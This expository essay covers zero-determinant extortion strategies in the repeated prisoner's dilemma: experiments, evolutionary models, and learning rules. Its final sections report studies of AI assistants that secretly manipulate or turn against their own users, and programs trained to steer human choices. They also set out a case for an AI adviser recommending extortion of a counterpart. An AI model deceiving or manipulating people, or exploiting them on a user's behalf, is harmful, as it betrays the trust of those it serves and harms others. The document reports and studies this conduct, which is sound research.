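People gave in most readily when they had little hope of getting better terms by refusing. The Chinese students knew that the program was fixed, the single players could lose their places, and the trust-game players faced a different partner each round. A student who might be playing against another student had more reason to hold out. Resentment may also have mattered, but the experiments have not measured it separately from the hope of better terms.

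People also needed time against a ZD program. The power to dismiss partners worked within 60 rounds, probably because players could see the penalty for defecting rather than having to infer it from partly random moves. An extortioner who can explain her terms and prove that she will keep to them might therefore need far fewer than 500 rounds. No experiment has tested this with a ZD program.

How much an extortionate player should demand is also an open question. In the first experiment, the program with χ = 1.5 earned 20.8 cents and the one with χ = 3 earned 19.2, although χ = 3 would have earned more from students who always cooperated. The difference is small and may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues tested only χ = 3. A program with a lower χ might earn more from people who know that it is fixed, if it brings more of them to full cooperation. At χ = 1.5 it would average 3.31 a round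 from someone who always cooperates, more than the 3.13 that the program with χ = 3 earned in its last 60 rounds.

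## Whether extortion survives in evolving populations

The programs in these experiments kept extorting however little they earned. In an evolving population, a strategy lasts only if it earns about as much as its competitors, because high scorers leave more offspring or attract more imitators. As a strategy spreads, its users also meet each other more often.

Sigmund and Nowak objected to the title of Press and Dyson's paper because two extortioners hold each other's surplus at zero. They concluded that a norm can spread without defeating itself only if its followers guarantee each other as much as they guarantee themselves, which leads back to tit-for-tat.

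### Evolutionary stability

The biologist John Maynard Smith proposed a test for whether a strategy can resist being replaced by another. Suppose everyone in a large population uses strategy A and a few newcomers use B, so almost every match is against an A player. A is evolutionarily stable if it scores more against A than any B does. If some B scores the same against A, then A must score more against B than B does against itself.

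A population of extortioners can't keep out players who always cooperate. Extortioners with χ = 3 get 1 a round from each other, while a newcomer who always cooperates gets 1.91 from each of them. Cooperation spreads but doesn't take over, because an extortioner among cooperators gets 3.73 while they get 3 from each other. The two strategies balance when extortioners make up 4/9 of the population, and everyone then averages 2.52. This balance is easily upset, because a defector who joins the mixture gets 5 from each cooperator and 1 from each extortioner, for an average of 3.22.

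In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) applied the test to the equalizer (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds every opponent's average payoff at 2. When it plays win-stay-lose-shift, both players cooperate in 3/11 of the rounds and both defect in another 3/11. The equalizer defects alone in 3/11, and win-stay-lose-shift defects alone in the other 2/11. The equalizer therefore averages 27/11, or about 2.455, and beats win-stay-lose-shift, which averages 2.

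| | Against the equalizer | Against win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| The equalizer's average | 2 | 2.455 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift's average | 2 | 3 |

Both strategies get 2 from an equalizer, so which one spreads depends on their payoffs against win-stay-lose-shift, where win-stay-lose-shift itself does better. If equalizers make up 60% of the population, they average 2.18 and win-stay-lose-shift players average 2.40. At 90%, the averages are 2.05 and 2.10. The gap shrinks as equalizers become more common but never disappears, so equalizers die out from any starting mixture, even though they outscore win-stay-lose-shift in every match between the two.

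Adami and Hintze confirmed this with the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. Simulations with 1,024 players gave much the same result.

The equalizer does win some of these contests. It would spread among players who always cooperate, since it gets 3.67 from them and they get only 3 from each other. It also narrowly beats a forgiving strategy that had evolved in Adami and Hintze's earlier work, scoring 2.125 against it, while that strategy gets 2.11 against itself. But this advantage disappeared once strategies could mutate. An equalizer's four probabilities have to satisfy an exact mathematical relationship, so a random change to one of them usually produces a strategy that no longer controls the opponent's score. Simulated populations that started with only equalizers evolved to play the forgiving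 strategy over about 500 generations.

### Matches won and points scored

The same gap between winning and scoring appeared in Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament, where the extortioner won often but came last on points. According to the Axelrod library's *Overview of past Tournaments*, the entrants included simple cooperators and defectors, several harsher and milder versions of tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, a random player and two ZD strategies, one extortionate and one generous.

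Five strategies are enough to reproduce the pattern. The next table covers long matches between every pair of strategies, including each strategy against itself. Both ZD strategies have χ = 2.

| Strategy | Average score | Opponents with a lower long-run average in their match |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 2.29 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 2.25 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.20 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1.98 | 2 |
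| Extortionate | 1.77 | 2 |

The extortioner scores 3.50 against the unconditional cooperator and 2.33 against the generous player, but only 1 against each of the other three. The generous player never outscores its opponent, but it scores 3 in three of its five matches.

In most population models, evolution favors players with a high average score, and beating the opponent matters only in very small populations. Dyson concluded from the tournament that cooperation loses and defection wins, which would follow if evolution instead favored players who beat their opponents.

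### How extortion helps cooperation to start

Extortion can affect how a population evolves even if it doesn't last. In the paper that gave the short proof of X's control, Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which a randomly chosen player compares scores with another and is more likely to copy the other's strategy if the other's score is higher. Occasionally a player switches to a random strategy instead. When only always defect and win-stay-lose-shift were available, the population could be stuck in defection for a long time, but adding extortioners got it out.

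Extortioners can help a population move from defection to cooperation. With the usual payoffs and χ = 3, a win-stay-lose-shift player among defectors averages 0.50, while the defectors get 1 from each other, so cooperation cannot start. An extortioner among defectors gets 1, the same as the defectors, so selection neither helps nor hinders extortioners, and they sometimes replace the defectors by chance. If a win-stay-lose-shift player then arrives, it gets 1.45 from each extortioner, while the extortioners get 1 from each other. Win-stay-lose-shift therefore spreads, and its users get 3 from each other.

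Tit-for-tat can play the same role, since it also gets a long-run payoff of 1 against defectors. Extortioners were never the most common strategy in these simulations.

Hilbe and colleagues tested how much this stepping stone matters in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*. They ran simulations in which players could use any strategy that forces a straight-line relation between the scores, then repeated them without the extortionate strategies and their close neighbours. Average payoffs fell at every population size. In large populations, cooperation almost never arose without extortioners, although extortioners get the lowest possible payoff from each other.

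Whether cooperation then lasts depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector averages 3 per round against a win-stay-lose-shift player, the same as two win-stay-lose-shift players get from each other, so the strategy has no reliable protection against defectors. Hilbe and colleagues used the donation game, in which win-stay-lose-shift is safe from any single defector if the benefit of cooperation is more than twice its cost.

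### Very small populations

In the simulations with five strategies, win-stay-lose-shift did better than extortion whenever the population had more than 1 + χ members. The reason is easiest to see when only one player still uses win-stay-lose-shift. At χ = 3, that player gets a surplus of 0.45 from each extortioner. Each extortioner gets three times as much, 1.36, from that match, but nothing from its matches with other extortioners. The table shows each player's total surplus over all their matches.

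| Population size | Total surplus of the one win-stay-lose-shift player | Total surplus of each extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 1.82 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 4.09 | 1.36 |

In a population of two, outscoring the opponent means outscoring the rest of the population, so extortion must win. In a population of five, a lone player facing four extortioners loses every match but profits from all four, while each extortioner profits only from its match with that player. A greedier extortioner beats the lone player by more, so it can survive in a somewhat larger population.

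Hilbe and colleagues also let mutants use any memory-one strategy. Extortionate strategies then appeared more often than expected by chance only when the population had about ten or fewer players. Larger populations mostly settled near win-stay-lose-shift and had higher average payoffs.

### Slow hosts and fast symbionts

Extortioners do poorly in a single population because they meet each other. They avoid this if the two players in every match come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, or a host species and the microbes that live inside it. But once the microbes cooperate, extorting hosts are tempted to defect, just as a single extortioner would be, so a host population that adapts quickly won't keep extorting for long.

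Hilbe and colleagues therefore varied how fast each side evolves. They used a model by Damore and Gore in which every host has its own group of symbionts, and members of both species reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. When the two species evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first by adjusting quickly to their hosts, but in the long run the hosts became extortionate. In one simulation, the hosts took more than 90% of the surplus on average, which corresponds to an extortion factor of at least 9.

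Biologists call this advantage of the slower side the Red King effect, in contrast to the Red Queen effect, where a species has to keep evolving just to hold its position. This is the population version of Press and Dyson's original setting. The slow hosts are committed because their strategies hardly change while the symbionts adapt, and the only symbiont mutants that spread are those that also benefit the host. The hosts don't need to understand or intend this. The 90% figure comes from a simulation with one choice of parameters, not from measurements of real species.

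### Why generous strategies resist invasion

Stewart and Plotkin showed in 2013 that the ZD strategies that do best within a single population are generous ones. Generous players score 3 against each other. An invader outscores a generous player in every match that isn't a draw, because the generous player accepts the larger loss, but the invader still scores below 3 in those matches.

Stewart and Plotkin asked when a generous strategy can resist being replaced. A new strategy that does exactly as well as the existing one will spread by chance from one player to a whole population of N with probability 1/N. They call the existing strategy robust if no new strategy has a higher probability of taking over. When scores have only a weak influence on who copies whom, a generous strategy is robust if χ is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1). This limit is 1.73 for a population of 10 and 1.97 for 100, and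 it approaches 2 as the population grows.

In a large population, their condition amounts to comparing average scores when newcomers make up a third of the players. A newcomer then plays two thirds of his matches against generous players and, compared with mutual cooperation, loses some amount m in each. A generous player plays a third of her matches against newcomers and loses χ × m in each. If χ is below 2, the generous players lose less on average.

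This assumes the most dangerous newcomers, who get 3 from each other. Suppose they defect in the first round, and from then on cooperate with anyone who did the same and defect against everyone else. These are the averages when they make up a third of the population.

| χ of the generous players | Newcomers' average | Generous players' average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.05 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
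| 3 | 2.49 | 2.23 |

A generous strategy must therefore punish defection hard enough to succeed in an evolving population. The generous program with χ = 3 that did well against the German students would be too forgiving to be safe there.

Stewart and Plotkin also proved that in any population of more than two players, selection favours a robust generous strategy replacing a ZD strategy that doesn't sustain full cooperation. They then simulated evolution over all memory-one strategies, and the population spent more than 100 times as long close to the robust generous strategies as it would have by chance. Hilbe and colleagues had found that ZD strategies as a whole do worse than chance in large populations. Both results can be true because robust generous strategies are a small part of all ZD strategies. For the same reason, 100 times the chance level may still be a small share of the time.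 Strategies close to win-stay-lose-shift also did well, although win-stay-lose-shift isn't robust.

Robustness doesn't keep out newcomers who do equally well. Someone who always cooperates gets 3 in a generous population, like everyone else, so unconditional cooperation can spread by chance. If the generous players have χ = 1.5, a defector gets 1.57 from each of them and 5 from each unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than 42% of the population, a defector averages more than 3 and defection can spread. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes a cycle in which extortioners help a population move from defection to generosity, unconditional cooperators weaken the generous players, and defectors return. Larger populations spend more of their time cooperating. *Game theory explains how cooperation evolved* (2015) reports later work by Stewart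 and Plotkin in which generosity was again precarious, because changing a single variable could bring extortion back.

### Partners and rivals

Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) extended this contest to strategies that are not ZD. They contrasted partner strategies, which seek mutual cooperation and penalize opponents who try to get more, with rival strategies, which never score less than their opponents. Generous ZD strategies are partners, extortion and always defect are rivals, and most well-known strategies belong to one group or the other. Murase and Baek (2021) state in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* that selection favours rivals when the population is small and cooperation is costly, and partners under the opposite conditions.

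A few strategies are both partners and rivals. Murase and Baek call them friendly rivals, and no newcomer has a better than neutral chance of replacing them, whatever the population size or the cost of cooperation. Tit-for-tat is a friendly rival as long as nobody makes mistakes. Mistakes stop it from being a partner because they lower the average payoff between two tit-for-tat players from 3 to 2.25 per round.

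Murase and Baek constructed a strategy that copes with rare mistakes by remembering the last three rounds. It cooperates after mutual cooperation. If cooperation has broken down recently, it counts who has defected more since then. The player with more defections cooperates and accepts punishment, and the other defects. Suppose both players use it and Y defects by mistake, so he gets 5 and X gets 0. In the next round Y cooperates while X defects, which reverses the payoffs. The count is now equal, so both return to cooperation. If there was no mutual cooperation in the last three rounds, the player defects, unless one player cooperated in the last round, in which case both try cooperating again.

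The drawback is a longer memory, which grows with the number of players. A three-player version needs five rounds of memory, because a player must tell whether one opponent is punishing another's mistake or simply defecting.

### Recognising one's own kind

Extortioners could avoid the losses they inflict on each other if they knew whom they were facing. Suppose that extortioners with χ = 3 carry a visible mark and always cooperate with anyone else who carries it. They then get 3 from each other. An unmarked newcomer gets at most 1.91 from them whatever strategy it uses, so it cannot invade.

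Adami and Hintze argue that ZD strategies with this ability can be evolutionarily stable while exploiting everyone else. But they also argue that the advantage won't last, because other strategies will evolve to defeat the recognition. In the example, a player who carries the mark and always defects gets 5 from every extortioner, so counterfeit marks would spread quickly.

Extortioners could also try to recognise each other by how they play, which is harder to fake. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) presents a method that estimates a player's four cooperation frequencies from the record of a match and calculates how far they are from the nearest extortionate strategy. The method works for players with any length of memory, and it picked out extortionate behaviour in a tournament of 204 strategies. But a player has to play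 many rounds before the frequencies become clear, and two extortioners who soon settle into mutual defection reveal very little about what they do after the other outcomes.

### Neighbours

In the models so far, every pair of players meets equally often. If players mostly meet their neighbours, and offspring or imitators live close to the player they resemble, similar players meet more often. Adami and Hintze point out that this makes it even more important for a strategy to do well against itself, which is bad for extortion.

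The effect of network structure on extortion depends on how many neighbours each player has. Ohtsuki and Nowak derived a payoff correction for networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours and scores only weakly influence who spreads. McAvoy and colleagues give the formula in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, and it can also be applied to the χ = 3 extortioner among unconditional cooperators. In a well-mixed population, the extortioner gets 3.73 against a cooperator, while cooperators get 3 from each other, and extortioners end up as 44% of the population. With five neighbours each, the extortioner's corrected payoff is 3.16 and the final share is about 10%. With four, the corrected payoff falls to 2.91, below the cooperators' 3, and extortion dies out.

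This calculation covers only one pair of strategies and one way of updating the population, in which neighbours compete to fill the place of a player who dies. Defectors would still replace unconditional cooperators on the network where each player has four neighbours.

### The freedom to leave

Players in these models cannot leave a match early. ZD strategies work because X can use later rounds to offset whatever Y gets now, but if Y can leave, those rounds may never happen. In *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, Kangas (2026) asked what X can still enforce if Y may end the relationship after any round.

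Suppose X cooperates in the first round and then plays the equalizer that holds Y's average payoff at 2. Y defects in the first round, gets 5 and leaves. X would have brought Y's average back down to 2, but only over hundreds of rounds.

Kangas's proof compares two plans for Y that are the same up to some point in the match. Under one, he leaves at that point. Under the other, he plays one more round, making a particular move, and then leaves. If X's equation holds for both plans, the extra round must have no average effect on it, whichever move Y makes. X therefore has to balance her equation within each round, without relying on later ones. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she can do this only by cooperating with the same probability in every round, regardless of what Y does.

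The remaining equations all include the length of the relationship. If X always defects, for example, her total score plus four times Y's equals five times the number of rounds. She can no longer fix Y's average, make the two scores equal or hold her surplus at exactly χ times his.

But an extortioner loses less than this suggests, because she doesn't need the equation to hold exactly. If she opens with a defection, her expected total surplus is at least χ times Y's, whenever he leaves. He can change the ratio by cooperating once and leaving, but he then loses 1 point and X gains 4.

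Leaving therefore helps Y mainly because he might find a better partner. Kangas treats this as a separate question and doesn't model it. If Y can find a partner who cooperates fully, he gets 3 a round instead of the 1.91 he gets by giving in to extortion at χ = 3. Even if he earns nothing while searching, he gains by leaving as long as the search takes less than 36% of his remaining time. If most of the population extorts, he probably won't find such a partner. Partner choice therefore hurts extortioners most when they are rare, which is when they would otherwise do best.

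### Selection on ways of learning

Press and Dyson's Y gives in to extortion because he changes his strategy whenever that raises his own score. In a population, this way of learning has to compete with others. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) studied this competition in a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Two players started from random memory-one strategies and learned at the same time. A selfish learner tries small random changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. When two selfish learners played each other, only about 6% of 100,000 runs ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection.

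The rival learning rule, which McAvoy and colleagues call "fairness-mediated team learning", mostly keeps changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are nearly equal, and changes that bring their payoffs closer together when they are far apart. In the donation game, it aims to raise the total every time if there is no gap between the payoffs, about 61% of the time if the gap is 0.1, and about 14% of the time if the gap is 0.2.

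Suppose that X learns this way, Y learns selfishly, and both start by always defecting. Two selfish learners never escape from this position. But X accepts changes that raise the total payoff when the two players' payoffs are equal, so she starts to cooperate occasionally. This lowers her payoff at first, and as Y gets ahead, she switches to changes that close the gap, which stops her from cooperating unconditionally. Once her cooperation depends on his, Y can raise his own payoff by cooperating more, so he does. Almost all of these pairs ended up cooperating.

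The learner needs to care about both fairness and the total payoff. A learner that cared only about fairness reached equal but low payoffs, and one that cared only about the total ended up cooperating with a defector. Combining fairness with selfishness worked no better than selfishness alone. Unbending strategies also push a selfish opponent towards fair terms, but they do it by staying fixed, while this learner keeps changing its strategy.

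McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete. Each player used one rule for a certain number of learning steps, and the rule whose users had earned more by then became more common.

| Learning steps before the rules compete | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning takes over |
| About 20 to 60 | Whichever rule is common enough at the start takes over |
| More than about 60 | Fairness-minded learning takes over |

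A selfish learner never did worse than a fairness-minded opponent in any of the games studied. Like Adami and Hintze's equalizer, selfish learners still died out because they do badly against each other, whereas fairness-minded learners do well against both kinds. On networks, where learners of the same kind meet more often, the fairness-minded rule can take over in fewer steps.

One limit of this result is that the fairness-minded learner must judge how a change would affect both players' payoffs, while a selfish one only needs to judge its own. Sixty learning steps may also take a long time, because each step follows a repeated game averaging 1,000 rounds in these simulations. McAvoy and colleagues tuned the learner's tolerance of inequality separately for each type of game, though they report similar results using one value for all games. Selfish learning can also survive in games where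 selfish players already reach the highest total payoff, even if they divide it unfairly.

### Fairness in the experimental data

McAvoy and colleagues checked their idea against the choices students made when playing ZD programs in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment. A selfish learner should come to cooperate fully with both the extortionate and the generous program, but a fairness-minded learner only with the generous one.

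In the first three rounds, students cooperated about 31% of the time with the two programs with χ = 3. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program and 33.3% with the extortionate one. McAvoy and colleagues simulated both kinds of learner against these programs, and only the fairness-minded learner, like the students, did not cooperate fully with the extortioner. The difference in cooperation between the programs was smaller when χ was 1.5, where cooperating with the extortioner leads to less inequality.

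These data are good evidence against purely selfish learning over 60 rounds, but they don't show that people use this alternative. Students who mostly copied the opponent's last move would also have cooperated more with the generous program. McAvoy and colleagues cite a later finding that the difference disappears when people know they are playing a computer, which they take as a sign that these people no longer care about fairness. But people who know that the program is fixed may instead have given up hope of better terms.

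## When only one side has an AI adviser

Extortion is difficult for an unaided person. X needs four exact probabilities, a way of choosing moves at random, and the patience to pass up short-term gains. An AI model can supply the probabilities and the random moves, and it may help X stay patient. If X has an AI adviser and Y decides alone, X could play Press and Dyson's strategy without knowing any game theory.

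### The argument

Suppose X and Y own neighbouring shops, and each decides every week whether to recommend the other's shop to customers. The payoffs are the usual ones for a prisoner's dilemma. X asks an AI adviser before each decision, while Y relies on his own experience. Five assumptions together imply that the adviser should recommend extortion.

1. The adviser works only for X and aims for her highest total over the whole relationship.
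2. X and Y deal with each other often enough for Y to learn what pays.
3. Y goes by his own earnings, so he will cooperate for a small share.
4. X can keep to a plan when a different move would earn her more that week.
5. X is willing to treat Y this way.

An adviser that considered only the current week would recommend that X defect. Y would learn to defect too, and each would average 1. If Y instead gives in to extortion at χ = 3, both do better, with X averaging 3.73 and Y averaging 1.91.

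Even an adviser that considers only X's payoff should sometimes recommend fairness over extortion. Suppose Y would certainly cooperate with a fair X, but would respond to extortion either by cooperating fully or by defecting for good. If he cooperates with probability q, extortion earns X an average of 1 + 2.73q, which is more than the 3 she would earn from fairness only if q is above 73%. The adviser should therefore recommend fairness if it thinks Y is more than about 27% likely to refuse. If X can return to fair play after a refusal, she risks less by trying extortion, but Y then has a reason to refuse.

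### Programs that learn to steer people

Programs can use records of people's past choices to learn how to steer later ones. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this simulated person, and tested the adversary on new volunteers.

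In one task, people chose repeatedly between two squares, and some choices earned them a cent. The adversary tried to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could decide when. The simulated person was based on the choices of 484 people. The 157 new participants chose the target 70% of the time. In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one.

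The adversary needed an accurate model of its victim. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm and then used it against the simulated person, the simulated person chose the target only 58% of the time.

A simpler program can do about as well if its designer understands people. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) wrote one by hand for the same task, on the theory that people like regularity. It rewarded the target at regular, slowly lengthening intervals and broke off the pattern when someone tried the other option. It won a competition with 3,521 participants, drawing 69.8% of choices to the target. People who faced it and divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, while the others who faced it collected 24.6.

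In these tasks the program controlled what each choice earned. X has less power in the prisoner's dilemma, because she can influence Y's payoff only through her moves, which also affect her own payoff. Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units and could pass some of them to the adversary, which played the trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount passed, and the adversary decided how much to return.

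One version of the adversary learned to maximise its own earnings. It began with high repayments, then cut them sharply, and repaid nothing in the last round. When someone invested only 4 units early on and these became 12, the adversary might return as many as 9. This cost it little and encouraged larger investments later. With 209 new participants, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. A second version learned to equalise the two players' earnings and reduced the gap between them, so the same method can also make outcomes fairer.

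Ten rounds were enough for the adversary here, while the Chinese students needed hundreds of rounds to learn to cooperate with a ZD extortioner. One likely reason is that people already tended to invest more after a good repayment. The adversary could use this habit straight away, whereas an extortioner has to teach people to keep cooperating with someone who often defects. An effective adviser might therefore prefer a plan that builds trust and then abuses it.

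These programs acted against people directly rather than advising anyone, but other experiments have tested assistants that turn against their own users. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant helped human teams for 10 rounds and then attacked them for 15, using a model of human behaviour. The 25 teams scored less than projected from their first ten rounds. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 233 people in which assistants with hidden aims swayed financial and emotional decisions. Assistants that had only a manipulative objective were about as effective as those that also used established psychological techniques. These results show that people are vulnerable to an adviser they trust, but Y does not have that relationship with X's adviser, which can reach him only through what X does and says.

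### Language models as players

X's adviser would probably be a language model, and these models can look ahead in repeated games. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments against classical strategies such as tit-for-tat, varying the chance that a match would end after each round. In nearly 32,000 written explanations of their moves, the models reasoned about how long the game might last and which strategy the opponent was probably using. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that this reasoning influenced the moves.

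Looking ahead does not guarantee good advice. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a fairly small reasoning model (14 billion parameters) play 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies. The model saw only the last ten rounds. Against an opponent that always cooperated, it usually identified the strategy by the middle of the game and then defected. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and defected for the remaining 23.

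The same model did badly against tit-for-tat. In almost half of those rounds it finished its reasoning with the wrong idea of its opponent, and in 94.6% of these cases it had considered the right one earlier. As mutual defections filled its ten-round record, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player who always defects. The two can look identical in such a short record. A model like this would recommend exploiting someone who never retaliates, but it could leave its user stuck in mutual defection with someone who would have returned her cooperation.

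Other models behave differently. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models often settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative strategies instead of exploiting them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs by provider and by model generation. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended not to forgive a single defection.

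No model in these experiments was asked to advise someone or to design a rule from which an opponent would learn to accept less. An adviser wouldn't have to invent such a rule, because Press and Dyson published the formulas in 2012. A model that knows them needs only the payoffs and a value for χ. The experiments also didn't test whether a model would suggest extortion to a user who simply asked how to earn more.

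### Enough rounds

X and Y meet once a week, so 500 rounds would take them almost ten years. Two people who deal with each other every working day would need about two years. Automated trading could produce that many rounds in an afternoon, but then Y would probably use a program too.

The time Y takes to give in also affects whether extortion is worthwhile. Suppose he would cooperate with a fair X from the start but resists extortion at χ = 3 for a while before cooperating fully. Compared with fair cooperation, X scores 2 points less in each round of resistance and 0.73 more in each later round. She needs 2.75 rounds of full cooperation to make up for each round of resistance. If he holds out for 100 rounds, she breaks even after round 375.

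An adviser could shorten this by helping X explain her terms, but Y would then learn that the deal was unequal and might refuse it for that reason.

### Keeping to the plan

To extort Y, X must not take more while he cooperates or give way while he refuses, and an adviser can only remind her of this. She must also sometimes defect against him when he has been cooperating, which she may find awkward if they know each other.

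Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, let people exchange messages with their partners in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but they punished a partner's defection only about half the time when they had threatened to do so. X may therefore find it easier to follow fair advice than advice that depends on punishing Y.

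X could instead delegate the whole game. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models wrote strategies in plain language, and the researchers turned these into programs that played matches of 1,000 rounds. A program can choose moves with exact probabilities and feels no awkwardness. But it commits X only if she cannot stop or change it. If she checks its results every month and can give it new instructions, Y can still hope that she will change her mind after a few bad months. Being able to intervene protects X from an agent's mistakes but makes her threats less credible.

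### What people want from a representative

Someone who wouldn't treat a neighbour unfairly might still want an agent to do so on her behalf. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues tested this with human representatives in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016). Of the 630 students in the experiment, 270 were in groups where representatives made the decisions. Each of these groups had 18 students, divided into six "countries" of three, and each country had €120 and one representative.

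Over ten rounds, the six representatives paid into a shared climate account. If the account reached €360, each country's members split its remaining money equally. If it fell short, everyone lost their remaining money with 90% probability. A fair contribution was therefore €60 per country, half of its money. Each group played three games. The first representatives were chosen at random, and the countries could re-elect or replace them after each of the first two games.

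The representatives whom voters re-elected after the first game had contributed less than those they removed, but after the second game this was only a tendency. Candidates also wrote pledges, which Milinski and colleagues classified as selfish or fair. Voters who had written selfish pledges chose selfish candidates 71% of the time, and those who had written fair ones chose fair candidates 79% of the time. Many people do want a selfish representative, but an adviser that recommended extortion to everyone would displease the many who don't.

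Selfish representatives also usually stayed selfish after voters re-elected them, again contributing less than a fair share in the next game in 34 of 42 cases. Fair players often made up for the selfish players' shortfall. They did so in 73 of 135 games across all versions of the experiment, including those without representatives. In the groups with representatives, this happened in 4 of 15 first games and 10 of 15 third games.

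Refusing to compensate for selfish players cost much more here than in the prisoner's dilemma. In one group of six individuals with €40 each and a target of €120, three selfish players contributed €44 between them. The three others contributed their fair share of €20 each plus the missing €16. The selfish players kept about €25 each and the others about €15. If the others had contributed only their fair share, the group would have missed the target, and those three would have kept €2 each on average. Milinski and colleagues suggest that these high stakes made people more tolerant of extortion.

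They called a player an extortioner if that player consistently contributed less than others and induced them to compensate, but they did not look for a fixed ZD rule. The representatives were also people, and it is easier to vote privately for a selfish representative than to make a selfish move oneself. The result therefore applies better to an AI agent that acts for its user than to an adviser whose user has to face Y.

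### How an unaided person might respond

If Y gives in, extortion mostly shifts gains from him to X. If he refuses, the gains from dealing with each other disappear.

In earlier experiments with ZD programs, Hilbe and colleagues' students mostly refused to give in, but people gave in more often when they had many rounds and knew that the program was fixed. Y's situation differs from both because his opponent is a person and he may not know that she has an adviser.

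In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people cooperated with an AI much more often when they could exchange messages with it. The 234 participants played seven games, with an 80% chance of another round after each round. Most played against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, and knew that it was an AI. These participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without messages, 84% with one conversation before each game, and 85% with a conversation before every round.

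When participants talked before every round, they cooperated slightly less with another person than with the AI, though this difference was not clearly significant. Their strategies differed more. Unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy with the AI, at 40%, but only 15% used it with another person, where tit-for-tat was the most common at 40%. Y is therefore more likely to copy X's defections if he treats her as an ordinary person, and tit-for-tat against an extortioner ends in mutual defection.

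These estimates are limited because the experiment did not test exploitation. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine of every ten games and rarely defected first, so someone who looks like an unconditional cooperator may never have had anything to retaliate against. If 40% of people really did keep cooperating whatever happened, a selfish adviser could recommend always defecting against them and would not need extortion.

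The payoffs in this game also limited what extortion could achieve. Mutual cooperation gave each player 30, and mutual defection gave each 17. A player who defected on a cooperator got 37, and the cooperator got nothing. Against a partner who always cooperated, an extortioner with χ = 3 could average 31.9 over a long game, only 6% more than under mutual cooperation, while the partner's average would drop from 30 to 22. A careful adviser would be unlikely to risk losing the partner's cooperation for such a small gain.

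### Agents of unequal strength

Y may not refuse a bad deal if he doesn't notice that it is bad. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 of the AI company's employees let versions of its model Claude buy and sell their belongings. Each person got $100 to spend and told Claude in an interview what they wanted. The agents then negotiated with each other without consulting their users.

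Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and carried out the deals from only one of the runs. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants learned about this difference only after completing the survey.

| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
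| Deals completed per person | about 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating, where 4 is even | 4.05 instead of 4.06 |

The better model was worth about 12% or 13% of the average price, which was $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them.

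Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 preferred those from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. This fits Anthropic's conclusion that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, but a modest preference for Opus could also go undetected in a group this small.

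Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to the prices, once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Some participants didn't want hard bargaining. One said that the deals would be with coworkers and that it was important to seem "nice and not a haggler".

These were single sales among colleagues, and both sides had agents. The advantage came from better bargaining, not from commitment in a repeated game. The experiment shows that a person can lose to someone with a better agent without realising it, but an extorted Y would have more evidence, since he could see X defecting after he had cooperated.

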